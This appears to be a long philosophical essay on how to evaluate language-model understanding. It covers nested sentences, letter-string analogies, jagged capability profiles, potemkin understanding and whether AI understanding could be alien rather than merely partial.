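In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", one clause sits inside another. The inner verb, "holds", must agree with the singular "man", even though "keys" and "cabinets" are both plural. Many linguists consider the ability to handle such nesting central to human language.

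In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Without the words "near the cabinets", the largest GPT-2 made almost no mistakes. With them, all four models preferred the incorrect "hold" to "holds", the inner verb, more than half the time. The team had earlier tested people on similar sentences in Italian. People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but did better than chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fall short at processing nested structure.

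In 2023 Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the comparison was uneven, because the people had received instructions, examples and feedback and the models had not. He gave a larger model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each test, and it did better than the people even in the hardest conditions. According to Millière and Rathkopf, models given such examples also handled deeper nesting than the people had faced. When Lampinen reanalysed the human results, he found that people performed close to chance the first few times they saw the difficult sentences.

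The examples might have taught Chinchilla the construction instead of just showing it what to do, but then the practice might have taught the people too. Chinchilla also succeeded with deeper nesting, which makes it less likely that it had learned a trick that worked only for sentences like the examples. GPT-3, which was larger than Chinchilla, had done no better than chance without examples, so size alone doesn't explain Chinchilla's success.

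### Letters in the wrong order

The dispute over letter-string analogies is harder to resolve. If a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l should change to i j k m. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) found that GPT-3 did better on such problems than 57 university students did on average, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

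Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar material. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) therefore used a made-up alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. In this alphabet, if b f z t changes to b f z n, then p d i c should change to p d i s.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled between two and twenty letters of the alphabet, and also made alphabets out of symbols. On the simplest problems, people got 75% right overall and did about equally well on every alphabet. GPT-4 got 45% right and GPT-3 got 49%, and both did much worse on unfamiliar alphabets. Even people did poorly on the most complex problems, getting 26% right compared with GPT-4's 20%.

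Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that shuffled alphabets require counting, which GPT-4 did badly. They let it write and run code, and it used code to number the letters without being told to. In the example above, 6 7 8 9 changes to 6 7 8 10, so 21 22 23 24 changes to 21 22 23 25, which is p d i s. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. When they told the version that could run code not to use it, it got 22.5% right, compared with 21.7% for ordinary GPT-4. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step helped, but it still did much worse than people.

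Lewis and Mitchell argue that the problems don't require counting, only knowing which letter comes next. When they asked GPT-4 for the next letter in each made-up alphabet, it was always right. When Webb and colleagues asked it for the interval between two letters, it was right only 10.8% of the time. These results are compatible, because GPT-4 could apply the relation "next" when someone named it but often couldn't identify the relation between two letters. That may not excuse its failure, since recognising a relation is arguably a large part of seeing an analogy.

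The two sides are also partly judging different systems. GPT-4 with code, an embedded system in Chen and colleagues' terms, could solve these problems. Webb and colleagues think it was human-like to translate the letters into numbers, since people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. Lewis and Mitchell answer that these puzzles were never supposed to involve arithmetic, and note that code helped less when the task was to sort letters or repair a sequence.

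In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) later gave simple letter-string problems to children aged seven to nine, as well as to adults and four models from 2024.

| Percentage correct | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
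| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models matched or beat the children on Latin letters, but all four fell well behind them on symbols. Stevenson's team checked whether the models lacked a more basic skill by asking them which symbols came one or two places before or after a given one. Several had trouble, but Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets. Its analogies still got worse, so a lack of this skill can't explain all of its failures.

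The study also limited each model's answer to ten tokens, which left no room to write out reasoning, while the children could think for as long as they liked. The results show that these models did worse answering immediately than the children did with time to think, but not how the models would have done with room to reason.

### What newer models have settled

The claim that transformers can't handle nested sentences is out of date, since Chinchilla could already handle them by 2023. The difficulty with questions about grammar probably matters less for today's leading models too, since the gap tended to shrink as models improved. Hu and Frank couldn't test the commercial models of the time, because their method needs probabilities that the companies didn't release.

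The letter-string scores no longer describe what AI can do. Lewis and Mitchell left testing models trained to reason at length for later work, and current systems routinely reason for longer and run code. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), such models got 83% to 91% of analogy questions right. Those were different questions, though, so the result doesn't show how the models would do with a shuffled alphabet. Better scores also wouldn't settle whether working out positions in an alphabet is part of the analogy or an extra demand.

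Critics and defenders agree more about method than about GPT-4. Melanie Mitchell worked on both Lewis's study and Stevenson's. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her 2025 NeurIPS talk, Mitchell urges AI researchers to adopt experimental methods from the study of babies and animals, much as Voudouris and colleagues do.

### Are people the only sure yardstick?

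People are the only undisputed example of a mind that thinks with language, and language models learn from what people write. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research on these models has to start from human cognition. They think human abilities should guide the search for abilities in machines, but that machines shouldn't have to share every human feature. If the definition of reasoning included having neurons, for example, no computer could count as reasoning, whatever experiments found.

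This argument works against definitions that mention neurons, but it leaves open which other human features are optional. Perhaps a system that reasons by analogy must find the relevant relation without being told which one to look for, or must transfer its reasoning to unfamiliar material as easily as children do. To defend such a requirement, researchers have to explain what the feature contributes, not just show that people have it. They could point out, for instance, that someone whose analogies work only with familiar letters will be little help with a new problem.

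"Human level" also depends on who takes the test and how much preparation they have. The people Lewis and Mitchell recruited online did better on the simplest letter problems than the students in Webb's study. People in the nested-sentence study went from near chance to better than chance with practice. For a fair comparison, researchers have to report both who was tested and how they were prepared.

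### Excuse or explanation?

If defenders of a model can blame every failure on an auxiliary factor, no result will ever count against it. A simple calculation shows how serious this problem is. Suppose each question has two possible answers. The model copes with the format of a question with probability d, and then answers correctly with probability c, which represents its competence. When it doesn't cope with the format, it guesses. Its expected score is

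score = d × c + (1 − d) × ½.

A score of 55% fits two models equally well: one that always handles the format but has almost no competence (d = 1, c = 0.55), and one that has perfect competence but handles the format only one time in ten (d = 0.1, c = 1).

Researchers can separate these cases by measuring d independently, using the same format to test something they already know the model can do. If the model gets 95% of those questions right, d is 0.9 and c can be only about 0.56, so the format doesn't explain most of the original failure. If it gets 55% right, d is 0.1, and the original failure is almost no evidence about the model's competence.

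Lewis and Mitchell ran a check of this kind with number puzzles, in which the solver fills the gap in a three-by-three grid. When they moved the gap from the bottom corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid, so trouble finding it is unlikely to explain the fall. Anyone who still thinks GPT-4 has the ability and something else lowered its score has to identify that cause and show that removing it restores the score.

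Webb's counting explanation does better by this standard. The team measured GPT-4's weakness at counting separately, and performance rose when GPT-4 could use code and fell back when it couldn't. But the code may have supplied more than the counting. A stricter test would print a number beside each letter of the made-up alphabet and leave GPT-4 to do everything else without code.

Help can also give away the answer, as Clever Hans's owner did by unintentionally cueing the horse. Researchers who give a model examples, hints or tools need to check that the same help doesn't let a system without the ability succeed. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to identify an auxiliary factor is to look inside the model. If such a factor caused a failure, the failure should come from parts of the model that play no role when it succeeds.

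Successes need the same scrutiny. On 18 problems that asked which of two stories was more like a third, GPT-4 got 86% right and people got 78%. But Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and only 13 when it came second. People did equally well either way. With so few problems, the size of the effect is uncertain, but some of GPT-4's success seems to have come from a preference for the first answer.

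Voudouris and colleagues give a similar example from image recognition. Some networks name objects in photographs more accurately than people do, yet fail after changes to the image that people can't see. The researchers conclude that these networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. Dismissing the networks just because people don't use those features would be chauvinism. A better objection is that the network's answer changes even though the object in the photograph is the same.

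## How should an uneven profile of understanding be described?

A profile describes what a system understands in each subject, and how deeply and robustly. A single score is shorter, but it can mislead badly when a system is expert at one task and poor at a similar one. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it summarises contracts and 45% of the time when it looks for missing clauses. Its average is 70%, the same as that of a model that is right 70% of the time on both tasks, but a lawyer would use the two models quite differently.

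### The jagged frontier

This unevenness is usually called the "jagged frontier", a term from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic work and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 tasks, such as developing ideas for a new product, those with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. On another task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The frontier is the limit of AI's abilities, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

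GPT-4 is long out of date, but the label is still in use. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who worked on the consultant study, called Anthropic's newest public model "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top. Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, and that no model met the standard on any task.

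Some of the 17-point gap may be chance, because these studies are small. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that a similar round in October had only 11 tasks. The leaders in that round, the slightly older models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't put them 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. The average also leaves out one task, making a basic chart, which Epoch had dropped because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

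A model can fail at a task without misunderstanding it. When Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a graphic, the fault may have been poor taste. A mistake by GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of a failure of understanding. It tested other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, mistaking the effect of an auxiliary factor, the token limit, for a lack of competence.

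Splitting an index into parts helps somewhat. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The choice of parts also matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their set of 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate to concentrate on those where they expect the best models to matter most. A different choice of fields might have put another model first, just as changing the weights can change which of two students ranks higher.

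### Levels of understanding an algorithm

Another way to describe a profile is to ask how deeply the system understands one subject. *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2025) defines five levels of understanding an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. You divide the larger number by the smaller, then divide the smaller by the remainder, and continue this way until the remainder is zero. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the GCD is 3, the last remainder before zero.

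| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get simple cases right | Find the GCD of 24 and 15 |
| 2 | Show each step | Find the GCD of 462 and 948, with working |
| 3 | State the general procedure | Write a program for any two integers |
| 4 | Find a case with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55 |
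| 5 | Work out what happens if the method or the input changes | Decide whether doubling the larger number always adds steps |

The answer to the level 4 example is 34. The answer to the level 5 example is no, because 3 and 2 take two divisions, while 6 and 2 take only one. Reid and Vempala count only the top two levels as deep, since a fixed program could reach the first three.

They tested the scale on 23 students, using Euclid's method and an algorithm for finding the largest possible flow through a network. The students' scores fell steadily from level 1 to level 5, and doctoral students did significantly better than undergraduates only at levels 4 and 5. This suggests that the levels measure depth of understanding in people.

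GPT-4's results followed the order of the levels less closely, since it was better at writing the program than at working through examples. It beat the undergraduates at levels 3, 4 and 5, and did worse than the doctoral students only at level 5. Its performance also varied within a level. On the network algorithm, it was better at explaining than at finding mathematical examples, while the students did about equally well at both. One question asked for a network in which the algorithm would use exactly six paths. Six of the nine students who were given this question drew six parallel routes, and the other three didn't try. The GPT models suggested networks too, but none of them worked.

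A statement like "GPT-4 reached level 4" would have been misleading, because it implies that GPT-4 had also mastered the lower levels. Reporting a score for each level avoids this. The sample was small, tiredness may have lowered the students' scores, and newer models may do much better, but the scale is still useful. The scale is harder to apply to a subject like law, where people may disagree about the correct procedure.

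### Dividing by ability

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues divide a system's profile by ability instead of by subject. They take ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, scored 57%. It got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

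The ten scores are much more informative than the total, which depends on how one combines them. Multiplying GPT-5's scores instead of adding them would reduce its total from 57% to zero. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cites an intermediate method, which penalises uneven profiles and gives GPT-5 about 24%.

A profile like this shows where a model falls short of a well-educated adult, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure. But its categories of ability come from research on how people differ, and a model's strengths may not fall into the same categories. A user also can't tell from full marks in mathematics whether the model can handle the particular calculation they need.

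Factor analysis takes the divisions from the models' own scores. It looks for a few underlying quantities that explain why some models do better than others. With a single factor, the score x of model i on test j, measured from the average for that test, is

x_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij,

where g_i is the model's general ability, λ_j is how much the test depends on that ability, and e_ij is whatever remains. If the remainders are small, one number per model is nearly enough to predict all its scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that they needed three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

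Models can have uneven profiles even when a single factor explains most of the differences between them. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on stating legal rules, and 20, 35 and 50 on applying them. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains every difference between the models. Yet each model scores 40 points lower on applying rules than on stating them. Factor analysis can't detect this gap, because it compares each model's score on a test only with the average score on that test.

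The result also depends on which models are in the sample. If the sample includes both tiny models and huge ones, the huge ones will probably score higher on nearly every test, and a general factor will explain most of the variation in scores. Among leading models with similar overall scores, the differences that this factor leaves unexplained matter more. For example, a buyer choosing between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 cares about their difference in software engineering.

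### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines the gap between stating a rule and applying it. It argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short test can expose the mistake. If models misunderstand haiku in ways that people never do, the same test may miss their mistakes.

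To state this formally, let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone S is a minimal set of texts such that, for every f in F_h,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

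A person who interprets a concept correctly in every case in its keystone set, S, must interpret it correctly in all cases. A model has potemkin understanding of the concept if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S but f ≠ f*, where f is the model's interpretation and f* is the correct one. The name comes from Potemkin villages, impressive façades with nothing behind them.

For example, suppose that people only ever think a haiku has a 5-7-5 or a 5-8-5 syllable pattern. A single 5-7-5 poem is then a keystone, because only people with the right idea will accept it as a haiku. A model that accepts any three-line poem about nature might accept it too, and so pass the test without understanding what a haiku is.

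Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined 94.2% of them correctly. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example that met certain conditions, or edit one. When they had to say whether something was an example, about 27% of their answers were wrong (a reported failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1). In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

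The team also tested whether each model was consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about 2% of the time. R1 still failed 39% of the time when it had to produce examples that met set conditions, so it may have had a stable but mistaken idea of some concepts, whereas GPT-4o's ideas seem to have been inconsistent.

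*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, giving a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people. The post also objects that the study had no human comparison group and that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. The first two objections are fair. The third applies to the classification results, but the post also halves the figures for producing and editing examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues hadn't doubled.

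Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection. They made the keystones harder by also requiring correct answers to several questions about examples, and found that this only modestly improved the models' chances of answering ten further questions all correctly. But that is a demanding standard, because occasional slips add up over ten questions, as they do over ten-step answers. The formal definition is stricter still, since one slip anywhere makes f differ from f*. They reply to the objection about the missing comparison group that some of the models' mistakes are ones no person who understood the concept would make. That is plausible for the rhymes, but it doesn't show how often people who can define a concept misuse it.

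Their evidence does show that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use a concept. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold today, but studies from 2026 have found related gaps. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on problems where the standard method stops being valid, and they solved only 42%. On the clearest of these problems, seven of the nine set-ups tested gave exactly the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted the standard method would produce. Letting the models reason helped but didn't eliminate the problem. One model correctly described a quantity as the average for a layer, then used it in the calculation as a flow through the surface.

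Results were more favourable in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), where models that had passed all the exams still got over 90% of the questions right after researchers reworded them or added irrelevant sentences. Models can also use words they can't define. In *KoAGE* (2026), which tested models on newly coined Korean words, commercial models got 85.9% of multiple-choice questions right for words they couldn't define, compared with 96.0% for words they could. A profile should therefore report defining and using separately, without assuming that either guarantees the other.

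### Rewriting "the model understands law"

Chen and colleagues use their questions about the system, the target and the meaning of "understands" as a guide for checking claims. They also ask whether the evidence justifies a claim as broad as the one being made. If it doesn't, they recommend narrowing the claim to a more specific system or target until it does.

"The model understands law" fails this check at almost every step. Suppose, though, that a law firm has tested an imaginary model, M, on whether an exchange of letters creates a contract. In English law, acceptance of an offer by post normally takes effect when the letter is posted, even if it never arrives. This is called the postal rule, and it doesn't apply if the offer says that the acceptance must actually arrive. After testing, the firm could write:

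> The November 2026 version of M, with a legal search tool but no help from a lawyer, can usually tell whether a simple exchange of letters forms a contract under English law. In 200 new cases, it gave the right answer for the right reason 92% of the time, and 90% of the time after we changed names and irrelevant details. When we changed a fact that mattered, it revised its answer correctly 78% of the time. It can state the postal rule and its exception but often misses the exception in practice, getting only 11 of 30 such cases right. We have not tested it on longer negotiations, other areas of law or other countries.

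The first sentence of the statement names the system and the subject. The right reasons and the revised answers show depth, and the changes to names and details test robustness. Nobody can fairly cite the statement as evidence that M understands tax law, or even all of contract law. A critic also can't use the 19 failures to dismiss M's grasp of contracts altogether, because the statement reports M's successes too. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could both accept the statement, even though they disagree about what understanding is.

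The statement still doesn't tell the firm whether to let M answer clients unchecked. That depends on the cost of mistakes. If p is the chance of a wrong answer, L is the average loss it causes and C is the cost of a check that would catch it, checking is worthwhile when

p × L > C.

Suppose a check costs £50 and a wrong answer costs the client £200. For ordinary letters, p is 0.08 and the expected loss is £16, so a check isn't worth paying for. For offers that require the acceptance to arrive, p is about 0.63 and the expected loss rises to about £127, which justifies the check. The firm can use M unchecked for ordinary letters and send the exceptions to a lawyer, as long as someone can recognise them.

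If the firm has to give one answer for all letters, it can't make this distinction. Suppose one letter in twenty involves the exception. The average expected loss is then about £22, still well below £50, so the firm says yes. That is reasonable on average, but nearly two-thirds of the clients whose offers contain the exception will get the wrong answer.

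## What would make understanding alien and not merely partial?

A system's failures alone can't show whether its understanding is partial or alien. The differences from people that remain when it succeeds are more useful evidence. If a system answers every question correctly but still differs from people in what it represents or how it works, a low degree of understanding can't explain the difference.

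A system's understanding of a subject is merely partial if the system represents some of what people can represent about the subject, and nothing else. It is alien in content if the system represents something about the subject that people cannot. Such a system may still lack much of what people can represent.

Content is one of four things that could differ in kind:

1. what the system represents;
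2. what gives its internal states their content, meaning what makes them about one thing and not another;
3. how its concepts are organised;
4. what mechanism produces its answers.

### What the system represents

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use "alien content" for content that people do not or cannot express. Their example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, although the details come from chess, which its successor AlphaZero plays. People naturally say that such a program doesn't see being several pawns behind as bad if it has more space on the board. This description uses human ideas and may not match what the program represents. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its internal states may stand for some feature of a position that "pawns" and "space" only approximate. Cappelen and Dever think alien content is highly plausible in AI systems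 because they acquire content so differently from people.

To show that the content is alien, researchers would have to find a state that reliably tracks some feature of the position and that the program uses to choose good moves, but whose content nobody can paraphrase. If the state instead tracked space, but less accurately than a good player does, the program would have a familiar kind of understanding to a low degree.

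In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund sorts Cappelen and Dever's cases into three kinds. The mildest is a strange predicate like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before then. A stranger system might have parts of speech that no human language has, instead of names and predicates. The strangest might have something like constraints on probabilities, instead of anything true or false. Eklund reserves "alien" for the last two, because a language with odd predicates still describes things as having properties.

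A language can look strange without being alien in this sense. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund gives the example of a language Jorge Luis Borges imagined, which has a verb, "to moon", but no noun for the moon. Verbs are still a familiar kind of word. Mahant's (2025) review of Eklund's book *Alien Structure* raises the opposite possibility, that beings could speak perfect English sentences and mean something alien by them. So the form of a system's output doesn't show whether its content is alien.

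Eklund's standard suits the study of language but seems too strict for understanding. A system with a predicate that no person could ever grasp would represent something that people can't, even if its grammar were ordinary.

### What gives its states their content

A metasemantics is an account of what makes words or mental states mean what they do. On one well-known account, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. Other accounts appeal to speakers' intentions or to conventions. Cappelen and Dever argue that philosophers designed these accounts around people. If a language model has no intentions, an account based on intentions can't explain what its words mean. Perhaps the conventions of English give GPT-3's sentences their meaning. Cappelen and Dever also consider a stranger possibility, that the meaning depends partly on how Common Crawl, an archive that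 supplied training text, extracts and stores web pages. This metasemantics would be alien, but the content could still be familiar, since "snow is white" might mean exactly what it means in English.

A language model's words would differ in kind from people's only if they related to things in a way that people's words never do. A model is connected with strawberries through people who wrote about them, but many people are connected with volcanoes in the same way, so this is a difference of degree.

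The relation must also be able to explain content. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying it's snowing, because rocks get their meaning from the position of their quartz crystals. Nothing about the crystals could explain why the rock's message would be true in snow and false in sunshine. They compare this with a recession among creatures that have no money. A slowdown in barter could count as a recession, but a general need for haircuts couldn't.

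Eklund doubts that AI is the best example for this argument. Philosophers already had Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. Swampman seems to have thoughts but has no evolutionary history, so accounts of content that require one are too narrow. With AI, a sceptic can say that people talk as if the systems had content only because it is convenient.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, later defended the view that models like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. If they are right, an account of meaning based on intentions might cover the models, which removes one reason to look for an alien metasemantics. Alien content would still be possible, because a system with beliefs could have some that people can't express.

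### How its concepts are organised

Two systems can represent the same facts but treat different concepts as basic. Suppose "bleen" applies to things that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before then. "Grue" is complicated to define in terms of green and blue, but "green" is just as complicated to define in terms of grue and bleen:

grue = green if observed before t, blue otherwise

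green = grue if observed before t, bleen otherwise

Each vocabulary can express everything the other can, but they lead to different predictions. After seeing many green emeralds, a person expects the next one to be green, while a system whose basic concept is grue predicts that it will be grue, which means blue if the emerald is first observed after t.

A system with a poor grasp of colour would make scattered mistakes, and more examples would reduce them. The grue system would make no mistakes before t, however many emeralds it saw, and its mistakes after t would all follow from one rule. That pattern would be evidence that its understanding differs in kind. Fragmented knowledge isn't evidence of such a difference, so the networks in Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis aren't alien merely because their knowledge is fragmented.

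Eklund considers whether language models might structure sentences differently from people. The philosopher Gabe Dupre argues that the models probably don't process language as people do. If that is right, their English sentences might look the same as people's but lack the same structure. Eklund finds this very uncertain, because a general learning system could acquire the ordinary structure too. A different structure is more plausible in a language that AI systems develop on their own.

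### What mechanism produces its answers

Vallverdú (2026) argues in *Alien Epistemologies* that AI systems are alien in kind, not only in origin, because their abilities come from statistical optimisation instead of evolution and a body. But a different origin doesn't guarantee a different understanding. Vallverdú also treats autism and ADHD as sources of alien ways of knowing, so "alien" here includes differences that people can often explain to each other.

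Better evidence of alien understanding would be a general procedure that differs from the human one and works at least as well. The network that adds on a clock by rotating angles has such a procedure, whereas a bag of heuristics may only be a worse way of adding. Dr Benchmark would say that the rotating network understands addition as well as a child who gets equally good results. Dr Decode might say that they understand it differently, and this needn't be mechanistic chauvinism if Dr Decode doesn't count the difference against the network.

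### Davidson's objection

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues that we can't make sense of a radically alien way of thinking. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience. Davidson assumes that two speakers share a scheme if someone could translate between their languages. An alien scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable.

The difficulty is with the word "true". Davidson follows the logician Alfred Tarski, who required an account of truth for a language to produce, for each sentence s, a statement of the form

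s is true if and only if p,

where p is a translation of s into the language we are using. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. If we can't translate a language, we have nothing to put in place of p. Davidson concludes that we don't understand what it would be for its sentences to be true.

Davidson also asks how we could discover that someone had alien concepts. Suppose a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat. The friend may have misidentified the boat or may use "yawl" differently. To decide, we have to assume that most of the friend's other beliefs are true. Without that assumption, we couldn't work out what any of a speaker's words meant, so we would have no basis for saying that their concepts differed from ours.

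Applied to AI, this becomes a dilemma. If researchers can say what a system's states represent, the content isn't alien. If they can't, they seem to have no reason to think the states represent anything.

One reply is that translation can fail in part. Davidson accepts that one language may have predicates with no match in another, provided that most of the rest translates. A chess program shares the board, the pieces and the aim of winning with human players, so one untranslated feature could stand out. Davidson adds that no general principle can settle whether such a difference lies in a speaker's concepts or beliefs. But researchers studying a network have evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacks about a speaker, because they can change the network's training or internal activity and see what happens. They may therefore find the state behind a decision without being able to put it into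 words. A follower of Davidson could still deny that such a state is a concept.

Another reply is that people can learn a concept without being able to paraphrase it. Children learn their first words without translating them from another language. Davidson could answer that once adults have learned an alien concept, they can add a word for it to English, and then it translates easily. That is true, but the concept was outside their language before they learned it. I think Davidson has a good argument against understanding that is alien in every respect, but not against a system with some alien concepts among many familiar ones.

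### Recognising alien content and talking about it

Cappelen and Dever suggest recognising alien content by asking what content is for. They imagine an obscure AI system that guides the world economy, whose outputs might represent probabilities over strategies in games it simulates. People attribute content to each other partly to judge whether actions and changes of mind are reasonable. We could judge this system by how well it guides the economy and how well it adjusts itself to spot opportunities. If the probabilities help explain its success or failure, that is a reason to treat them as the content of its outputs.

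This works only if content plays a similar enough role for the system as it does for us. If it doesn't, Cappelen and Dever propose asking a more general question about what gives content its role, then still more general ones as needed, without limit. Eklund thinks this endless series is a sign that something has gone wrong, and that a single general account of meaning should cover both people and machines.

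To talk about alien content, people could coin a word, such as Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish", and define it as "whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy but gives little insight, just as someone could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek and still have no idea what that is. It would be better if "gloobish" simply meant the property itself, with the system only determining which property that is. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure people can defer to an AI system in this way, because deferring to someone may involve treating them as knowing more.

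Richardson (2026) argues in *How to Speak an Alien Language* that people could coin a word for anything an alien language refers to, but might not be able to understand that word directly. Understanding a word directly means entertaining its content on hearing it, while understanding it indirectly requires only knowing what it means. Richardson calls a language alien if understanding all of it directly takes cognitive resources that people don't use to understand human languages.

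### A property with no name

Suppose a system examines blood samples and flashes a red light for some of them. Everyone whose sample sets off the light develops a certain illness within a year, and nobody else does. We can say that the system classifies perfectly only because the illness gives us an independent check. We can call the samples that set off the light "gloobish".

Doctors may only be missing a word for the property. For example, researchers might find that a sample is gloobish when it contains more than twice as much protein A as protein B. Doctors already understand every part of that definition, so the property isn't alien.

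Doctors may be able to learn the concept even if nobody can find a definition. They could study images of 500 labelled samples, then sort images of 200 new ones, half of them gloobish, without seeing the light. They would get about 100 right by guessing. If they got 190 right, they would have learned something, though perhaps only a visible sign that usually goes with being gloobish. To check, researchers could test them on gloobish samples that lack the sign and other samples that have it, and ask them to use the concept in new predictions. If they passed, the concept would have been alien to them only until they learned it.

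If the doctors never did better than guessing, the concept might be beyond human capacity, or it might require an intermediate idea that nobody had taught them. A person who knows no algebra can't learn calculus from a definition, but can learn it in stages. The doctors might also only need more time. If a sample is gloobish when an odd number of 300 proteins are above normal, doctors can understand the rule and apply it with a pencil, even if they can't see the answer at a glance.

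A better candidate would be a property whose shortest rule, R, took 100 million bits to state, or about 4,000 pages of text. Nobody could keep that in mind. The rule would also have to be much shorter than D, a full list of possible samples and their labels, or the system might only be memorising. If h is the length of the longest rule that a person can master, the property is beyond people but still open to understanding when

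h < L(R) ≪ L(D).

A new concept might shorten the rule, so doctors' failure so far can't prove that the property is permanently beyond them.

The system's understanding would be alien, or different in kind, if no extra memory, time or practice would let people master the rule, because the property required a sort of representation that they don't have. The system's perfect record couldn't establish this. If a person with a much larger memory could master the rule, the system would be ahead only in degree, even if people could never have that much memory.

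### Can a system that learned from people be alien?

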